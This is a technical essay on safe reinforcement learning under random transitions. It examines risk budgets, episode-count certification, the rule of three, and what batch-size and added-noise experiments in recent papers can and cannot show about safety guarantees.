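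Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use similar conditions for reaching and returning in an algorithm that also maximises reward. Their transitions are deterministic too, and only reward and safety are unknown. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, assume known transitions for simplicity and refer readers to *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) for unknown ones. One visit is enough in that setting only because the transitions are still deterministic.

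These proofs depend on determinism most in their return condition, which requires an action that leads back towards the safe states. With random transitions, the same action may lead back on one attempt and over a cliff on the next. Suppose the rover drives along a ledge and has a 1% chance of slipping off at each move. From ten moves out, it has only about a 90% chance of getting back. If its designers require 95%, it can go no further than five moves out.

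Each trip also adds risk. Twenty round trips of five moves each way add up to 200 moves, and the rover has a 13% chance of surviving all of them. In the deterministic proof, it can cross a safe state any number of times. Turchetta and colleagues rely on this because their rover typically makes far more moves than measurements.

With random transitions, a proof can require that every possible next state is safe and allows a return. This would rule out the whole ledge, and the designers would have to know every possible outcome. Alternatively, a proof can require only that the agent can return with high probability. Turchetta and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind by Moldovan and Abbeel, which considers only policies that let the agent recover from any state it visits. It solves a large linear program at every time step, which takes a lot of computation even for small problems.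 If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner also needs confidence intervals for them, like those in the shield by Galesloot and colleagues.

### Equal cost, unequal risk

Because noisy outcomes differ between episodes, two policies with the same expected cost can have very different chances of incurring any cost. Suppose a drone makes 100-second flights and incurs a cost of 1 for each second in a forbidden zone. One policy cuts a corner of the zone and spends one second there on every flight. Another keeps clear of the zone, but on 1% of flights a gust blows the drone in at the start and it stays inside for all 100 seconds. Both policies have an expected cost of 1 per flight, but the first is 100 times as likely to enter the zone.

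If N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode of T steps, then

$$P(N\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[N]\;\le\;T\,P(N\ge 1).$$

The conservative approximation to (1 − δ)-safety is based on the left inequality, and the right inequality holds because no episode contains more than T unsafe steps. With an expected cost of 1 and T = 100, the probability of any failure can be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. The two drone policies are at the ends of this range.

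Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, use the left side to turn a limit on cost into a limit on risk. Discounting weakens this result, because late failures count for less. Paternain and colleagues can then guarantee safety only up to a chosen time T, and only if

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,P(s_t\text{ is unsafe})\;\le\;\gamma^T\delta.$$

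With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.018 for 100 steps but about 0.000002 for 1,000.

Because the approximation is conservative, it can reduce reward. Chen and colleagues bound this loss by roughly λδ for long episodes, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint on expected failures. The loss is therefore small when the constraint is easy to meet. Their bound assumes a policy class that can represent every policy. They also derive a gradient for the probability of staying safe, so a learner can train on that probability instead of the approximation. Their guarantee for the resulting algorithm covers safety and reward only on average.

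### Small risks over many steps

Suppose the probability of failure is 0.001 at every step, whatever has happened before. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

| Risk per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

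To keep the total risk at 5% over 1,000 steps, the risk per step must be about 0.00005. A limit on discounted cost can fail to bound this total risk. At γ = 0.99, a policy with a risk of 0.001 per step has a discounted cost of at most 0.1, however long the episode lasts.

In most environments the risk depends on the state, but the long-run pattern is similar. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, show that for a fixed policy and large t, the probability of staying safe for t steps from state s is approximately

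$$P(\text{safe for }t\text{ steps}\mid s)\;\approx\;c\,\phi(s)\,\rho^{\,t}.$$

Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the operator that updates safety probabilities by one step, φ is the corresponding eigenfunction, and c is a constant. The value of ρ lies between 0 and 1. A safer starting state has a larger φ(s), but ρ is the same for every starting state. If ρ is 0.999, the probability of remaining safe halves about every 693 steps. The formula assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any other before failing, along with some technical conditions.

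Jang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.6. The other four outcomes, moving in one of the other three directions or staying put, each have probability 0.1. Leaving the map or entering a forbidden cell is a failure. The chance of survival differs between three starting cells, but in the long run it falls at the same rate for all three. With this noise, a policy can only delay failure, because from every cell some sequence of unlucky moves leads off the map, and given unlimited time one of these sequences will occur.

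No policy can have zero probability of failure when noise can carry the agent from every state to an unsafe one. Normally distributed noise can do this in a single step. Suppose a drone hovers 0.5 metres from a wall, and at each step a gust moves it by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres before it returns to its position. The probability that it hits the wall is about 0.0000003 per step, or 25% over a million steps. At one metre from the wall, the risk is negligible for any realistic flight, though not zero. In such an environment, no policy meets a cost limit of zero, and SB-TRPO's convergence theorem, where it applies, guarantees convergence only to the lowest achievable cost.

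Hovering at 0.5 metres would be safe if gusts could never exceed 0.3 metres, but the learner cannot prove such a bound from data. After 10,000 steps without a larger gust, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of one is still 0.03% per step.

### Shields and risk budgets

A shield with a known model can deal with outcome variation without any estimation error. Let m(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

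$$m(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,m(s').$$

A program can calculate m for all states and block actions that are too risky. But a fixed threshold for each action lets the risks add up, as in the ten-junction example. A shield with a *risk budget* keeps track of how much risk the agent has already taken. With a budget of 0.1, the vehicle can take one shortcut with a failure probability of 0.1, but must then use the safe road at the remaining nine junctions.

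*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the risk budget to environments without a known model. This budget is the expected discounted cost the agent may still incur. A neural network called the *backup critic* estimates the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after each action. At every step, the policy proposes actions and assigns a budget to each. If the average of these budgets exceeds the remaining budget, ProSh's shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until it no longer does.

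In the two-route example, suppose the policy always proposes the fast route and the budget is 0.05. A perfect critic estimates the fast route's cost at 0.1 and the safe route's at 0, so the shield chooses each route half the time, which is the exact optimum. If the critic estimates the fast route's cost at 0.08, the shield allows it 62.5% of the time, and the true expected cost is 0.0625, above the budget. ProSh makes the same error here as the plug-in policy.

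Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this error is bounded. If Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and the initial budget d is large enough for the safest policy by the critic's estimate, expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The constants differ slightly between versions of the theorem. The bound holds for random transitions and at every point in training, but it is useful only if the critic is accurate. At γ_c = 0.99, keeping the excess below 1 requires an error below 0.005 for every state and action. The theorem gives no number of samples that achieves this. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite results under which the error goes to zero, but the one for tabular learning requires enough exploration of all actions, including dangerous ones. They leave a margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy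 early in training to future work.

The proof that ProSh can reach the optimal reward covers only deterministic environments. With random transitions, ProSh gives every possible next state the same spare budget, even if taking a risk earns more reward in some states. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to end up in either of two towns. Taking a risk has an expected cost of 0.1 in both towns, but earns a reward of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. With a budget of 0.05, ProSh takes the risk half the time in both towns and earns 2.75 on average. Always taking it in the first town and never in the second has the same expected cost and earns 5 on average.

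Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. Its average cost stayed below the limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. On the two navigation tasks, its cost was below the limit only on average. The researchers count ProSh as unsafe on one of them, and on the other its cost exceeded the limit when variation between seeds is included. The experiments compared costs and rewards but did not measure the critic's error, so they do not directly test the bound.

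### Counting safe episodes

SPoRt, by Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limits the probability of failure and needs neither a model nor a critic. It starts by testing a *base policy* on N independent episodes. If none of them fails, the true failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, where

$$\beta=(1-\epsilon)^N.$$

A hundred failure-free episodes show, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails in at most 3% of episodes. A similar calculation covers tests with some failures. The 3% limits the probability of failure in an episode, while the 95% is the confidence level over the test data. The result holds for any transition noise because it depends only on the outcomes of complete episodes.

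The second step extends the guarantee to a new policy. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities and its action probabilities, and only the latter change with the policy. If the new policy makes no action more than α times as likely as the base policy does, no trajectory of T steps becomes more than α^T times as likely. The new policy's failure probability is therefore at most

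$$\epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T.$$

During training, SPoRt adjusts every policy to stay within this ratio before the agent acts. The guarantees for all these policies depend on one test of the base policy, so the confidence level does not fall as the number of updates grows, whereas it would with a union bound.

The disadvantage is the exponent T. Cloete and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding a hazard. They obtained a bound of 0.009 for the base policy from about 10,000 episodes. They also limited episodes to 21 steps by making the robot choose actions less often. With α = 1.12, the bound rose to about 0.1 and the robot reached the goal 2.1% faster. With α = 1.25, the bound reached 1, which provides no information. In an episode of 1,000 steps, even a tenfold increase in the bound would let an action become at most 0.23% more likely.

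The actual risk was far lower. For values of α up to 1.25, tests on 1,000 episodes gave upper bounds of about 0.025. When Cloete and colleagues trained the new policy with the ratio limit in place, the test bound stayed at about 0.025 even at α = 100, and the robot was 14.3% faster. Testing that final policy would justify its use, but the robot would first have to run it without a meaningful guarantee.

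### SafeAdapt and sampled actions

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) adapts a policy to a new task while keeping it safe on the original one, without estimating probabilities. A user-supplied function labels an action unsafe if it has *any* chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. SafeAdapt then calculates a range for each of the policy network's parameters such that every policy within these ranges chooses safe actions on the original task. After each update, it moves any parameter outside its range back to the nearest permitted value.

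The labels cover random transitions, provided the user knows every possible outcome. But the theorem also requires a safe action in every state that has an unsafe one. On a slippery lake where the agent can slide sideways, a path between two holes may have no safe action. In the two-route example, SafeAdapt would label the fast route unsafe, always take the safe one, and receive a reward of zero.

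The theorem also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that this avoids analysing randomly sampled actions, which can be unsafe even when the most probable one is safe. If these states have at most M safe actions each, their certificate requires the safe actions to have a total probability above M/(1 + M). When M = 3, this threshold is 75%, which ensures that the most probable action is safe, but a policy that samples its actions could still choose an unsafe one almost a quarter of the time. Over ten visits to such states, the probability of at least one unsafe action could approach 94%.

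This gap matters during training because PPO, which Anisimov and colleagues use for adaptation, explores by sampling actions. The certificate also does not cover the new task, where different actions may be dangerous.

In the 4 × 4 frozen lake experiments, all ten SafeAdapt policies remained safe on the original task. Without the parameter ranges, 10% of trajectories were safe on average, with a standard deviation of 30% between runs. One run always safe and nine never safe would give exactly these figures. One would expect such all-or-nothing results if neither the transitions nor the actions were random, so the experiment probably did not test SafeAdapt under transition noise.

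## What can large-sample experiments show?

Many papers on safe reinforcement learning combine an exact-solve guarantee with experiments that run for millions of steps. It is tempting to connect the two as follows:

1. Sampling error shrinks as the amount of data grows.
2. The experiments used a very large amount of data.
3. The algorithm must therefore have behaved almost as the exact theorem predicts.

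This argument relies on two assumptions that are usually false: that the amount of data is a single quantity, and that the algorithm differs from the one the theorem describes only because of sampling error.

### Four kinds of sample size

An experiment can be large in at least four ways. The last column of the table gives the figures for the SB-TRPO experiments by Wagner and colleagues.

| Quantity | Effect of increasing it | SB-TRPO experiments |
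|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Makes each update's estimates more accurate | 20,000 steps |
| Total training steps | Allows more updates | 20 million steps, or 1,000 updates |
| Evaluation episodes | Measures a policy's reward and cost more precisely | Last 50 training episodes |
| Random seeds | Shows how much results differ between training runs | 5 |

Only a larger batch reduces the sampling error in a single update. On the two routes, a learner that makes 1,000 updates with 100 fast trips per update uses 100,000 trips in total. If it discards each batch after use, it still has a standard error of 0.03 at every update. Training for twice as long would add another 1,000 updates that are just as noisy.

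Long training can still lead to a good final policy, because small steps can improve a policy on average. But it doesn't restore a guarantee that every update is safe.

Batch size can be misleading because some methods compute each gradient from only part of the batch. All the methods that Wagner and colleagues compared collected 20,000 steps at a time. SB-TRPO, CPO and C-TRPO computed one policy gradient from all 20,000, whereas a Lagrangian version of PPO computed each gradient from 64.

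### Twenty episodes per update

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot problems. In the Goal tasks, a small robot must reach a target without touching hazards. The robot is either Point, which can turn and move forwards or backwards, or Car, which has two driven wheels. In Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. The researchers used the hardest level of the navigation tasks and set the cost limit to zero for every method.

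| Task | Method | Episodes with no cost | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| Point Goal | CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| Point Goal | C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| Car Goal | SB-TRPO | 66% | 2.1 | 18 |
| Car Goal | CPO | 82% | −0.89 | 13 |
| Car Goal | C-TRPO | 89% | −2.1 | 8.5 |
| Hopper Velocity | SB-TRPO | 100% | 860 | 0.0003 |
| Hopper Velocity | CPO | 100% | 880 | 0 |
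| Hopper Velocity | C-TRPO | 82% | 6.9 | 0 |

None of the three methods came close to perfect safety on the Goal tasks. Only SB-TRPO had a positive reward, but about a third of its episodes were unsafe. The reward depends partly on whether the robot moves towards the target, so the negative rewards of CPO and C-TRPO suggest that these methods were safer mainly because their robots stayed away from it. On Hopper Velocity, SB-TRPO and CPO did about equally well, given that SB-TRPO's reward had a standard deviation of 377 between runs.

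Each update uses a batch of 20,000 steps, which is only about 20 episodes because a Goal episode lasts 1,000 steps. If 34% of episodes are unsafe, as for SB-TRPO on Car Goal, a batch contains about seven unsafe ones. An average cost of 18 over all episodes means an average of about 53 per unsafe episode, assuming that the cost and safety figures describe the same episodes. The batch average then has a standard error of at least 5.6, almost a third of the average cost. The learner has to rely on these seven or so unsafe episodes to adjust a neural network with roughly 8,000 parameters.

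As a policy becomes safer, each batch contains less information about danger. If 1% of episodes are unsafe, 82% of 20-episode batches contain no unsafe episode, and SB-TRPO then uses the whole step to increase reward. With 200 episodes per update, this would happen in only 13% of batches.

### What caused the remaining failures?

Wagner and colleagues attribute the differences between SB-TRPO's theory and its training curves to finite samples, quadratic approximations and sparse costs. In the Goal tasks, for example, costs are sparse because the robot receives one only when it touches a hazard. In Swimmer Velocity, where a swimming robot must obey a speed limit, some updates failed to lower the cost, which they attribute to estimation noise. In Car Circle, where a robot must circle without leaving a marked area, some policies reached nearly zero cost and then became unsafe again. They attribute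 this to the update rule, which doesn't take into account how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe, a limitation that exact gradients would not remove.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not distinguish between them. Wagner and colleagues varied the safety bias, the length of training and the use of learned value estimates, but not the batch size. Their results still indicate that sampling error was not the only cause.

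Training for 125% longer on Point Button, where a robot must press the right button among moving obstacles, continued to improve both reward and cost, so the original runs had not finished optimising. Because the batch size was the same, the improvement came from more updates rather than more accurate ones.

The safety bias also affected the outcome on Point Button and Car Goal, where values between 0.6 and 0.9 produced a nearly linear trade-off between reward and safety. Some of the unsafe episodes at the standard value of 0.75 therefore reflect a choice to pursue reward.

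The most informative comparison is between SB-TRPO with and without *critics*, neural networks that estimate future reward or cost. Critics usually make gradient estimates less noisy but introduce a systematic error. SB-TRPO normally uses observed returns instead. When Wagner and colleagues added critics, average cost rose from 18 to 25 on Point Goal and from 15 to 36 on Point Button. Reward also rose, from 2.4 to 5.0 and from 1.9 to 5.0 respectively. They suspect that the updates shifted towards risk because the reward critic was fairly accurate while the cost critic learned little from rare unsafe events. A larger batch alone would not correct such a systematic error.

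Wagner and colleagues also measured the angles between the updates and the gradients. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60–70 degrees to the reward gradient, while those of CPO and C-TRPO were mostly at 90 degrees or more. They present this as empirical confirmation of their theorem, and it does show that SB-TRPO pursues reward more consistently. But the true gradients are unknown in these tasks, so the angles are measured against estimates. Because SB-TRPO chooses its updates to agree with the estimated cost gradient, a small angle to that estimate does not establish that the true cost fell.

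### What would perfect data achieve?

Even if the batches had been large enough to remove sampling error, SB-TRPO's theorem for gradient steps would not guarantee a safe policy after 1,000 updates, so a failure rate of 34% doesn't contradict it. A failure rate of zero wouldn't confirm it either, because a method without a theorem might also reach zero on an easy task.

Larger batches could even make some methods less useful. When the limit is zero, a single unsafe episode in a batch triggers C-TRPO's recovery step, which ignores reward. If 89% of episodes are safe, as on Car Goal, C-TRPO can consider reward in only about one update in ten with batches of 20 episodes, and in fewer than one in 10,000 with batches of 80. The larger batches would detect more violations, but the robot would have almost no opportunity to learn its task.

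The benchmark also does not test C-TRPO's own safety theorem, which does not apply at the benchmark's cost limit of zero. With that limit, the estimated margin is zero even after a batch with no cost, and C-TRPO's barrier is infinitely steep at zero margin. This may explain why C-TRPO earned so little reward on Hopper Velocity although its average cost was zero.

### C-TRPO at a positive limit

Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO under conditions closer to its theory. They compared ten methods on eight tasks, with positive cost limits, five seeds and 10 million steps per run. On average, C-TRPO's final cost was below the limit, whereas CPO's was above it. C-TRPO's reward was competitive with the best methods, and its cumulative violation (cost regret) was notably lower than that of other high-reward methods. P3O, a version of PPO with a penalty on cost, had even lower cost regret, but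 its cost stayed far below the limit and it earned less reward.

The averages in this comparison are *interquartile means*, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. With 40 runs per method, each mean covers the middle 20 and omits the ten with the highest costs. This is sensible for comparing typical performance, since a few extreme runs can dominate an ordinary average, but the worst runs matter most for safety. A method's final cost could be below the limit by this measure even if a quarter of its runs greatly exceeded the limit.

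Sampling error also affects cost regret. Nobody knows a policy's true expected cost in these simulators, so researchers estimate each violation from episodes. Overestimating the cost can add to the total, but underestimating it can't take a violation below zero. Suppose a learner on the two routes always follows the exact optimum, which has a cost of 0.05. Its true cost regret is zero, but if researchers estimate its cost from 100 trips per update, they will measure an average violation of about 0.0086 per update, or 0.86 after 100 updates. With 10,000 trips per update, the total falls to about 0.09. Researchers who use larger batches can therefore report lower cost regret even if the policies are identical.

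In most tasks, C-TRPO's cost regret grew more slowly as training went on. Milosevic and colleagues suggest that its estimates became more accurate. This is possible because its critics learn from many batches, but more training steps do not reduce the error that comes from a fixed batch size. The recovery step may also have helped, since it ends only well below the limit and so gives the next updates more room for error. When tested separately, the barrier and this recovery rule each reduced violations.

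### When a larger batch means older data

Even an experiment that varies the batch size may not isolate sampling error. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) applies trust regions to language models that learn to solve mathematical problems and write code. PPO's *clipping* stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio. TROLL instead limits the KL divergence for each token. If the new probabilities are too far from the old ones, it replaces them during training with the closest distribution inside the trust region.

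With larger batches, TROLL continued to work well, while clipping became clearly worse. The learner in this experiment splits each batch into *minibatches* and updates the model after each one, without generating new responses in between. This may explain why more data did not help clipping.

Suppose each minibatch contains 64 responses. A batch of 256 then provides four updates, and the last one uses responses from a model that is three updates old. Doubling the batch to 512 provides eight updates, and the last one uses responses from a model that is seven updates old. The larger batch makes the data older without reducing the sampling error of each gradient, which still comes from 64 responses.

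Becker and colleagues say that larger batches mean older data. Their result is good evidence that TROLL tolerates older data better than clipping does. It doesn't show whether more accurate estimates make trust-region updates more reliable, because the experiment changes the age of the data along with the batch size.

SB-TRPO avoids this problem by making one update per batch, but a similar problem arises if the total number of steps is fixed. With 20 million steps, increasing the batch from 20,000 to 80,000 steps reduces the number of updates from 1,000 to 250. The policy might then end up worse simply because it was updated fewer times.

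### Measuring the effect of batch size

A cleaner experiment would vary only the batch size and fix the total number of updates, the number of updates per batch and the size of the trust region. After each update, the researchers would measure the new policy's cost on the same number of fresh episodes for every batch size, because otherwise a more precise measurement could be mistaken for a safer policy.

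Suppose this experiment produced the following average costs above the limit. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Steps per update | Average excess cost |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18 |
| 80,000 | 11 |
| 320,000 | 7.5 |

Sampling error halves when the batch grows by a factor of four. If its contribution to the excess cost does the same, these figures fit the formula

$$\text{excess cost}=4+14\sqrt{\frac{20{,}000}{N}},$$

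where N is the number of steps per update. Sampling error would then account for 14 of the original 18, while the remaining 4 would come from other sources, such as biased critics or steps that are too long. No batch size could bring the excess cost below 4. If the excess cost stayed at 18 for all three batch sizes, sampling error would be an unlikely explanation.

A run of 1,000 updates with 320,000 steps each would take 320 million steps, 16 times as many as Wagner and colleagues used. A method that takes less compute is to freeze a few policies during training and estimate their cost gradients repeatedly with different batch sizes, much as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues did for reward. This would show how accurate the gradients are, but not how their errors add up over a training run.

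Large batches are particularly useful for ruling out sampling error as an explanation. If a learner on the two routes makes a million fast trips per update, the standard error of its estimated failure rate is only 0.0003. If its policy still has a true cost of 0.06, there must be another cause, such as a wrong simulator or unfinished optimisation.

### What clean test episodes certify

Researchers can test the final policy's safety without knowing whether the training algorithm satisfied any theorem. As in SPoRt's test of its base policy, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate q after n independent episodes without a failure is the value at which such a clean run has a probability of only 0.05:

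$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a policy fails in at most 1 in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 30 million steps, more than the 20 million in an SB-TRPO training run. If one failure occurs, the required number of episodes rises to about 47,000.

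Wagner and colleagues report that 100% of SB-TRPO's episodes on Hopper Velocity were safe, but they do not say how many episodes they used to measure safety. They average reward and cost over the last 50 episodes. If they also measured safety over 50 episodes for each of the five seeds, 250 safe episodes would limit the average failure rate of the five policies to 1.2%. However, SB-TRPO's average cost is above zero, at about 0.0003, so at least one of the episodes in that average was unsafe. C-TRPO's average cost of zero is inconsistent with only 82% of its episodes being safe, so the cost and safety figures probably cover different episodes.

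The last 50 episodes of training also come from several policies, since at 20 episodes per update they span about two and a half updates. The rule of three applies to one fixed policy, so a proper test would freeze the final policy and run new episodes. The policy should also select actions in the test exactly as it will on the deployed robot. A policy that adds random variation to its actions during training may have a different failure rate when it always takes its average action.

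A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A policy with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a failure. If its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. To pass reliably, a policy usually needs a failure rate far below the one being claimed.

The optimiser's curse applies to these tests too. Suppose ten policies each fail slightly more than 3% of the time. Each has almost a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Researchers who pick a policy because it had no failures therefore have to test it again before certifying it.

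Thousands of test episodes can establish that one trained policy is safe, but estimating how often the training method produces safe policies requires many training runs with different seeds. Even if all five training runs end with a perfectly safe policy, the 95% upper bound on the probability that another run produces an unsafe one is 45%.

Testing the final policy gives no assurance about the 999 policies before it. By the union bound, certifying that all 1,000 policies have failure rates of at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence for the whole set, would take about 99,000 failure-free episodes per policy. That is roughly 100 billion steps in total, about 5,000 times as many as the training run used.

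## What can added-noise experiments show?

Researchers add noise to an experiment to test how much disturbance a method tolerates. The noise can change what happens to a robot, or only the learning algorithm's estimate of what happens. A good result with one kind of noise may not carry over to another.

| Where the noise enters | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | A gust moves a drone | The method works when transitions are random |
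| Action | A motor turns slightly more than commanded | The method tolerates imperfect execution |
| Observation | A sensor misreports the robot's position | The policy copes with wrong information about its state |
| The algorithm's estimates | The program adds a random number to the estimated cost | The method tolerates estimation error |

The first two kinds overlap. If a motor adds a random amount to every command, the same command in the same state can have several outcomes, so action noise makes transitions random. But it produces only disturbances that the motors could cause. Noisy leg motors can make a robot stumble, but they can't reproduce the effects of a side wind or a patch of ice.

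### Making a simulator less predictable

Many simulated benchmarks have almost no transition noise of their own. A physics simulator calculates the next state from the current state and action with fixed equations, and an Atari game runs the same program every time. Episodes differ mainly because the starting position or hazard layout varies and because the policy samples its actions. These differences cause sampling error, but the same action in the same state leads to practically the same next state every time. Experiments on such benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about random transitions, whatever their batch size.

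Researchers commonly add randomness in one of three ways. In a slippery grid, the agent moves in its chosen direction with a probability of, say, 0.9 and otherwise goes somewhere else. With *sticky actions*, which are common in Atari games, the simulator repeats the previous action instead of the new one, often with probability 0.25. This prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising one sequence of moves. It also makes the next state depend on the previous action, so the agent's description of its state is incomplete without that action. In robot simulators, researchers can apply random forces to the robot's body, which is the most direct way to create transition noise.

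### Noise in the cost estimates

Milosevic and colleagues tested how inaccurate cost estimates affect C-TRPO. On AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, they added white noise of varying strength to the estimated cost values. White noise averages zero and is independent from one value to the next. Cost regret rose with the noise, and the final reward fell slightly at a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

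The robot's physics stayed the same throughout, so the experiment measures sensitivity to estimation error and not to random transitions. In this respect it resembles an experiment with smaller batches. If an estimate from N trajectories has standard error s/√N and the researchers add independent noise with standard deviation σ, the total error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{N}+\sigma^2}.$$

In the two-route example, the failure rate estimated from 100 fast trips has a standard error of 0.03. Adding noise of the same size raises the error to 0.042, the same as with 50 trips. Added noise can therefore imitate a smaller batch but not a larger one. The rise in cost regret suggests that better estimates would have reduced C-TRPO's violations, but it doesn't establish how many would remain with perfect estimates.

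White noise is also a mild kind of error because averaging over a batch reduces it, while the systematic errors in a learned cost estimate remain.

### Noise in the actions

A second experiment added noise to a robot's actions while it learned. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) study robots with a separate *recovery policy*, which takes over whenever the robot leaves a region its designers consider safe and returns it to an upright position. Their method, also called SafeExplorer, trains the main policy with PPO but computes the gradient only from steps when that policy was in control.

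SafeExplorer relies on determinism in one place, when it assigns a value to a state in which the recovery policy takes over. It bases that value on what happened next. If the robot returned to the safe region after k steps, the value is γᵏ times the estimated value of the state it returned to, and if the robot fell, the value is a discounted penalty. With deterministic transitions and a deterministic recovery policy, every attempt from the same state would end the same way, so one attempt gives the right value apart from any error in the estimated value of the return state. With noise, the robot might recover from the same state nine times out of ten, but the value recorded after each attempt reflects only one of the two outcomes.

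Daneshmand and colleagues trained SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. They added normally distributed noise to every action of both policies and used ten random seeds per noise level. The table gives the total number of falls during training and the final reward, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Standard deviation of the action noise | Falls during training | Final reward |
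|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 ± 211 | 4,609 ± 1,062 |
| 0.05 | 182 ± 267 | 4,212 ± 587 |
| 0.10 | 388 ± 329 | 2,813 ± 981 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 ± 1,807 | 1,863 ± 542 |

The paper's table leaves out the last row. The paper mentions it only in the text, as a "known out-of-regime failure mode", because the noise is then about as large as the recovery policy's own actions. That explanation is reasonable, but a reader who looks only at the table would see a gradual decline instead of a tenfold increase in falls.

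In the other rows, the effect of noise on falls is less clear. From no noise to 0.05, the average number of falls rose by 18, but the standard error of this difference is about 108, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with more than twice as many falls. The increase of 224 falls at 0.10 is slightly less than two standard errors. The drop in reward at 0.10 is much better established, at almost four standard errors.

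Daneshmand and colleagues tested only SafeExplorer with action noise, so their results don't show whether it tolerates noise better than PPO does. Without added noise, PPO fell 5,505 times on average in the same experiments, more than three times as often as SafeExplorer did at the highest noise level. HalfCheetah is also a favourable test because its recovery policy rarely fails. In replays from states that a trained policy had reached, the recovery policies for HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot Go1 succeeded 97–100% of the time. The rate for Ant, another four-legged robot, was 70–91%, so the same noise might be more harmful there.

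### Noise in the transitions

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, changed the transition probabilities between training and testing. Their agent had to cross a 5 × 5 grid with three walls to reach a reward in the opposite corner. During training, each move succeeded with probability 0.9. For testing, the absolute changes to the transition probabilities summed to ρ = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

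Moving probability from one outcome to another changes two entries, so ρ = 0.3 can lower the chance of a successful move by at most 0.15, from 0.9 to 0.75. The shortest route takes eight moves, and the probability that all eight succeed can fall from 43% to 10%.

Dong and colleagues compared an ordinary learning algorithm with a version that plans for the worst transitions within distance ρ. The second version earned more reward at all three levels tested. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and it has no cost limit, so it is evidence about reward, not safety. The test conditions matched the kind and size of change that the second version had planned for.

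Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) include a safety requirement in a more recent study, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They limit the highest cost at any single step instead of the total. Their algorithm adds a safety margin to its cost estimates during training to allow for changes in the dynamics. They tested their policies in simulators with altered dynamics and report that the method enforced the limit effectively and still earned high rewards. This supports the method for the changes they tested, but not for larger ones.

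Random transitions also change the meaning of their constraint. The stated goal is that no state the agent can reach has a cost above the limit, but their method uses the recursion

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,c(s)+\gamma\max\big\{c(s),\;\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\},$$

which averages over next states. For short episodes they set γ to 1. Suppose an agent starts in a state with cost 0 and moves to a state with cost 10 in 1% of cases. The recursion gives 0.1, so a limit of 1 appears to be met although the agent can reach a cost ten times as high. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that the two constraints are equivalent in the deterministic case. With transition noise, a policy can satisfy the constraint used in training and still break the original one.

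### From a few noise levels to "robust"

If a method's performance holds up at every noise level in an experiment, how far that shows the method is robust depends first on when the researchers added the noise. Adding it during training makes the task harder and also corrupts the data from which the policy learns. SafeExplorer's extra falls could come from either effect. To separate them, one could freeze the policies trained with and without noise, then test each with and without noise. Adding noise only during testing, as in the grid experiment, measures how well a finished policy copes with a change it has not experienced. It doesn't show whether the algorithm could have learned under those conditions.

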